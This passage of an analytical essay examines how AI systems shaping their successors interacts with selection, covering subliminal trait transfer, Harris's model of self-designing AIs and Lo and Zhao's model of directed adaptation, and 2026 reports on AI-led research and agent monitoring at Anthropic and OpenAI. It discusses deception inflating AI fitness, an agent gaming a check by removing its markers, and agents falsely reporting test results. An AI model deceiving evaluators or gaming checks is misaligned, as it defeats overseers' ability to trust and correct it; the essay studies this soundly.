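A filter of this kind works only on traits that show in the text. Traits can also pass between models without showing in the text, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the original finding by Cloud and colleagues that a model trained on another model's output can acquire its traits even when the output is only number sequences, provided that both have the same base model. A word filter could not detect a trait such as a fondness for owls in those sequences.

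Researchers still dispute whether this works across different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model by 16.8 percentage points. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

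*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, finds that the effect can occur between models that differ in starting weights, training text, size or architecture. The effect may also depend on the training method, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it vanishes when training adjusts all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. Hidden transfer to a new base model therefore seems possible but fragile, and developers have more reason to worry about habits that are present in the text but hard to recognise. OpenAI could find the goblins by searching for a word, but if a popular coding agent tends to report passing tests that it never ran, someone would have to rerun the tests to know which reports to exclude from the next model's training data.

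## What happens when AI systems design their successors

OpenAI's goblins passed from one model to the next as a side effect of training. AI systems shape their successors more directly when developers have them write code, plan experiments and propose designs for the next system. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement if each improved system helps make further improvements. The objection from design rests on the assumption that the designers are people, so it needs rethinking when AI systems help design their successors.

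Two mathematical models from 2026 treat design and selection as parts of one process. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, asks which AI systems become common when AIs propose their own successors and people allocate the computing power. His model includes human choices, which Tyler Cowen had asked for. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population adapts through selection alone, inherited learning, and a search that the agents direct themselves.

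### A tree of programs

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, so a biological population can settle into a steady balance. An AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it, and that successor might do the same. Harris therefore places all possible programs on a tree that branches for ever. The population starts at one root program and moves one step further along the branches in each generation. It practically never returns to an earlier program, because there are so many others. (The number that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.)

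Each program has a set of probabilities for the successors it might propose. People do not control these. Harris does not attribute intentions to the program either, since its proposals follow mechanically from its code and the computer it runs on. Each program also has a fitness, which is the amount of computing power people choose to give its descendants. They might base this on test scores or on their impressions from talking to the system. The population then changes by a simple rule:

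amount of successor = amount of parent × parent's fitness × probability that the parent proposes that successor

In the objection from design, engineers supply the foresight. In this model, AIs do all the designing and people do all the selecting, much as Boudry and Friederich's dog breeder does. The model is therefore a good test of their view that control over copying can make up for a lack of foresight.

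### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose that a root program with a fitness of 1 is equally likely to propose two successors, Sprinter and Builder. Sprinter does its tasks so well that people give it a fitness of 3, but the successors it designs have a fitness of only 1. Builder has a fitness of 1 and designs successors with a fitness of 2. From then on, every program designs successors exactly as fit as itself. (The numbers are invented.)

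| Generation | Amount in Sprinter's line | Amount in Builder's line | Builder's share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 57% | 1.57 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8 | 84% | 1.84 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 128 | 99% | 1.99 |

People gave three times as much computing power to the better performer, but average fitness still fell from 2 to 1.25. In the Price equation, the selection term for that step is +0.5 and the transmission term is −1.25. Design had a larger effect than selection, but it lowered fitness, which nobody wanted.

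Builder's line wins in the end because of what Harris calls its lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program, let Z(*s*) be the total amount of its descendants after *s* generations, and the exponent is

g = limit of Z(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows

A line's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation over the long run. Sprinter's descendants always total 3 units, and the *s*th root of 3 approaches 1 as *s* grows, so Sprinter's exponent is 1. Builder's descendants total 2^(*s*−1), which gives an exponent of 2. When one line has a higher exponent than all the others together, its share of the population approaches 100%. Selection in this model therefore favours systems that design successors people will reward, even if people see nothing special in the systems themselves.

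A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its parent's, because the parent's total already includes everything the descendant will produce. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two possible children, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and the differences halve at each step. Only the line that always follows the fitter child lasts, and its fitness approaches 2. A line that follows the less fit child at the first step can improve at every later step, but its fitness can never exceed 1, so its share shrinks towards zero.

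### Locked copies

Fitness does not have to rise in the model. In the simplest counterexample, every program proposes just one successor, which is always less fit than its parent. People can allocate computing power however they like, but they have no better program to give it to. Harris finds it odd that a capable AI would design worse successors, though he notes that a temporary decline might lead to later success, as it did for two ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent.

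He then adds a condition that rules out such declines. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of proposing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and proposes only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest level that any line of descent can reach or approach, and almost the whole population ends up close to that level.

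Suppose every program in the small tree proposes a locked copy with probability 0.2 and otherwise behaves as before. Locked Sprinters then triple every generation, while Builder's line only doubles, so under this condition the better performer wins instead of the better designer. Locked Sprinters make up 13% of the population in generation 2, 75% in generation 6 and 95% in generation 10, when average fitness is 2.95.

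Harris proves that locked programs, which design nothing new, take over nearly the whole population, so the improvement comes with a loss of invention. The guarantee of improvement depends on most of the population becoming ordinary replicators that inherit everything from their parents, which is also the condition under which average fitness rises in the simple version of Fisher's theorem.

Developers could easily produce locked copies of an AI system by storing its weights and running them again. They would find it harder to keep a copy's fitness constant, though a program's fitness never changes in the theoretical model. A system that received a great deal of computing power in 2024 would receive little in 2026, because better rivals have arrived and customers expect more.

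Guarantees about fitness weaken when their assumptions are relaxed. If each program has only a probability η of proposing some successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness may keep fluctuating, and its long-run geometric mean is only guaranteed to be at least η times the maximum. With η at 0.2 and a maximum of 3, that lower bound is 0.6, which is below the root program's fitness. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking may fail to remove bad systems. A new program can be so fit that it overwhelms all the older locked copies and fills much of the population with useless successors, and this can happen repeatedly.

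### When deception adds to fitness

Reaching the highest possible fitness helps people only if they reward what they want. Harris considers the case where an AI can mislead its evaluators, so that its fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deception. He assumes that a deceptive AI is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. Under locking, with limited fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, because the sum cannot reach its maximum while either part is below its own.

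People control every allocation of computing power in this model, so the result counts against the idea that control over copying is enough. But the theorem concerns the distant future and does not give the number of generations deception needs to spread. Suppose capability contributes 2 to fitness and deception adds 0.5. Deceptive programs then have 1.25 times the fitness of honest ones and would take 42 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. If deception adds only 0.02, they would take 924 generations. The critics' point about the small number of generations therefore still applies, at least until AIs can produce and test successors quickly.

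The additive formula also leaves out punishment. If evaluators gave no computing power to programs they caught deceiving them, deception in the first example would be an advantage only if they caught fewer than 20% of cases, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, so that an AI can no longer gain descendants by misleading a person. He acknowledges that programs could still raise their scores without doing the task. Lo and Zhao describe such a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers the check relied on. Anyone who later read the score would have been misled, even though the agent had not deceived a human evaluator.

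Harris shows that people's expected welfare converges to the level the fittest systems provide, as long as the harm any one program can do is limited. Without that limit, the expected outcome could be terrible even as the share of bad programs shrinks to almost nothing.

### Three ways to adapt

Harris works out the long-run outcome for a population of self-designing AIs, while Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly a population adapts when its environment changes.

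In their model, every individual picks action A or action B in each generation, and only one of the actions works. A works with probability *p*, and B works the rest of the time. Individuals who pick the working action all have the same number of successors, and the others have none. A lineage's behaviour, *f*, is the proportion of its members who pick A. A lineage whose members all pick the likelier action dies out the first time that action fails, so a lineage does best over the long run when *f* equals *p*.

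Growth regret is the expected growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from this optimum:

regret = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Information theorists call this formula relative entropy, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Regret is zero when *f* equals *p*, and near that point, doubling the error roughly quadruples the regret. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, regret is 0.081, so the lineage typically grows 7.8% less per generation than the best one would.

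Suppose that *p* has just changed from 0.4 to 0.6. Almost everyone still behaves in the old way, but one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new optimal behaviour. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The population improves only because the adapted lineage leaves more successors.
- In Lamarckian evolution, members of the other lineage also learn, and their successors inherit what they learned. In each generation, learning closes a fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the optimum.
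- In agent-directed evolution, members of that lineage also generate *n* variants of their behaviour before they learn. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ, and an evaluator keeps the best. The agents decide how large *n* should be.

Selection between the two lineages continues in all three cases. The table shows the average number of generations the population needs to reduce its regret to a given fraction of the original, based on 200,000 simulations with λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5.

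| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 5 variants | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Much of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare lineage to become common. Once regret is down to 10%, Darwinian evolution needs another 35 generations to reach 0.1% and Lamarckian evolution needs 22, a much smaller gap than in the first row. Each tenfold reduction in the adapted lineage's starting share adds about 28 generations to the wait. If the right behaviour is absent at the start, Darwinian evolution never finds it, because the model has no mutation, but learning still can.

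The ranking depends on how well the agents learn. Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution is fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour. In the example the right-hand side is 7.8%, so learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. With λ at only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reduce regret to 1%, well behind the Darwinian 145.

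### More variants

Each additional variant speeds up adaptation in this model, but by less than the one before. If one variant can close almost the whole gap (ρ = 1), the long-run rate of adaptation keeps growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of variants. If one variant can close at most half the gap, even an unlimited number of variants makes adaptation only about 2.3 times as fast as a single variant does. A population with 20 variants per generation needs 3.7 generations to reduce regret to 1%, compared with 4.1 for a population with five.

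An agent that cares only about speed would generate as many variants as it could run. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, in which about 10,000 agents worked at once and reached a proposed solution in 88 hours. An agent that also counts the resources it uses would stop much sooner, and would search less on harder problems. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, the most economical number of variants is five when one can close up to half the gap and three when it can close up to a fifth. When a variant can close no more than half a per cent, searching is not worthwhile.

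### Fast progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then drop the assumption that the evaluator is correct, and suppose that evaluation, learning and search all target some other behaviour. The agents approach this wrong target exactly as fast as they would the right one, and more variants get them there sooner. They keep improving by the evaluator's measure, but their true regret never disappears, because it settles at the regret of the target itself.

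How much harm this does depends on how wrong the target is. If the true optimum is 0.60 and the evaluator aims at 0.55, agents that start at 0.40 still eliminate 94% of their regret. A target of 0.30 would leave them worse off than when they started. With a target of 0.65, they would reach the optimum and then move past it, while their measured performance kept improving.

Selection can still correct the population, because the small lineage with the right behaviour keeps growing faster than the misdirected one. Its growth advantage is small if the error is small, so the correction can take a very long time. The next table applies the theorem to the earlier example, where the correct lineage starts as one in 10,000 and the true optimum is 0.60.

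| Evaluator's target | Lasting loss of growth per generation | Generations until the correct lineage is half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0% | about 450 |
| 0.55 | 0.5% | about 1,800 |
| 0.58 | 0.08% | about 11,000 |

Misdirected agents with one variant per generation would remove 99% of their regret, as the evaluator measures it, in only about six generations. For hundreds or thousands of generations after that, anyone who relied on the evaluator would think the population was well adapted.

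Lo and Zhao's model favours design by assuming that every variant and lesson moves an agent towards the evaluator's target. Real self-improvement has side effects. For example, one coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after saving its own strategies. Harris makes the opposite assumption, that successors can be arbitrarily bad unless locking preserves something better. Neither model lets AIs merge their code, cooperate with one another or change their designs in response to what people do. Lo and Zhao also hold the agents' ability to learn and search constant, although recursive self-improvement is meant to increase it. If that ability grew, the agents would reach a wrong target even sooner.

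### How much of the designing AI systems do now

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind this figure. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude leads a piece of work, meaning it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that none of its research was at AL5, where a system would also identify the problem and deploy the solution.

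Anthropic calculated the share from internal records such as Slack messages, with its own models as raters. A model that overestimates what AI contributed would inflate the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without the records. They have little other evidence because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

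Anthropic's February risk report made an earlier attempt to measure this with a survey of model use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the survey and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The review predates the 26% figure and does not cover it. METR also objected that the report had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The same caution applies to taking reassurance from the fact that no work has yet reached AL5.

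OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows more clearly where people are still needed. By mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 working days for every day its research staff worked. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Since this counts only successes, agents must have finished fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue and which systems to scale up.

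On this evidence, current AIs mostly design parts of their successors, and people choose the parts and put them together. OpenAI calls its system an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction. By March 2028, the company hopes to have an automated researcher, which according to Fortune (2026) would set its own research questions and need less supervision. Such a system would be much closer to the program in Harris's tree.

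His other assumption, that people allocate the computing power, already has a good example. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, and staff moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models. People clearly controlled the allocation, but holding back one line of models gave more resources to the others, whose share then grows as it would in the tree.

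Control over the finer choices is less secure. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000. Mint reports that another automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that only about 50 reach a person. These systems check what agents do and don't choose the next model, but they show how much judging people already delegate.

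The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. A developer can work faster by letting AI review the code too. If AIs both propose successors and judge them, people control fitness only as far as they can check the AIs' judgments. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit would have access comparable to employees'. They would provide the kind of second opinion that the agents lack in Lo and Zhao's wrong-target case.

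### What better design leaves for selection

Critics of the evolutionary argument expect selection to matter less as design improves. Lo and Zhao's model supports this view when the evaluator's target is correct. As the other lineage learns to behave like the adapted one, the difference in their growth disappears, and selection no longer changes their shares of the population. In the example with inherited learning, the adapted lineage's share typically rises from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000 and then stops, so the population adapts almost entirely because individuals learn.

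With a target of 0.55, the same lineage eventually replaces all the others. The agents are equally skilled designers in both cases, so how much selection still changes the population depends on how far the behaviour they aim for is from the behaviour that leaves the most successors.

In Harris's tree, better design can increase the influence of selection. When an AI proposes radically different successors, people choose from a wider range of systems, so their criteria for allocating computing power matter more. If those criteria reward deception, more inventive AIs may find forms of deception that the evaluators have never seen.

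Lo and Zhao treat the behaviour that leaves the most successors as the right one, and they see it as good news when selection corrects a design that aims at something else. For AI products, the behaviour that leaves the most successors may not be the right one. Suppose customers reward a little deception, but a developer trains its agents to be honest. In the model's terms, honesty is then the wrong target, and selection favours the deceptive lineage. If the honest agents grow 0.5% less per generation, better design tools will make them honest sooner but won't remove that disadvantage. Removing it would require changing what customers reward or stopping the deceptive agents from being copied.
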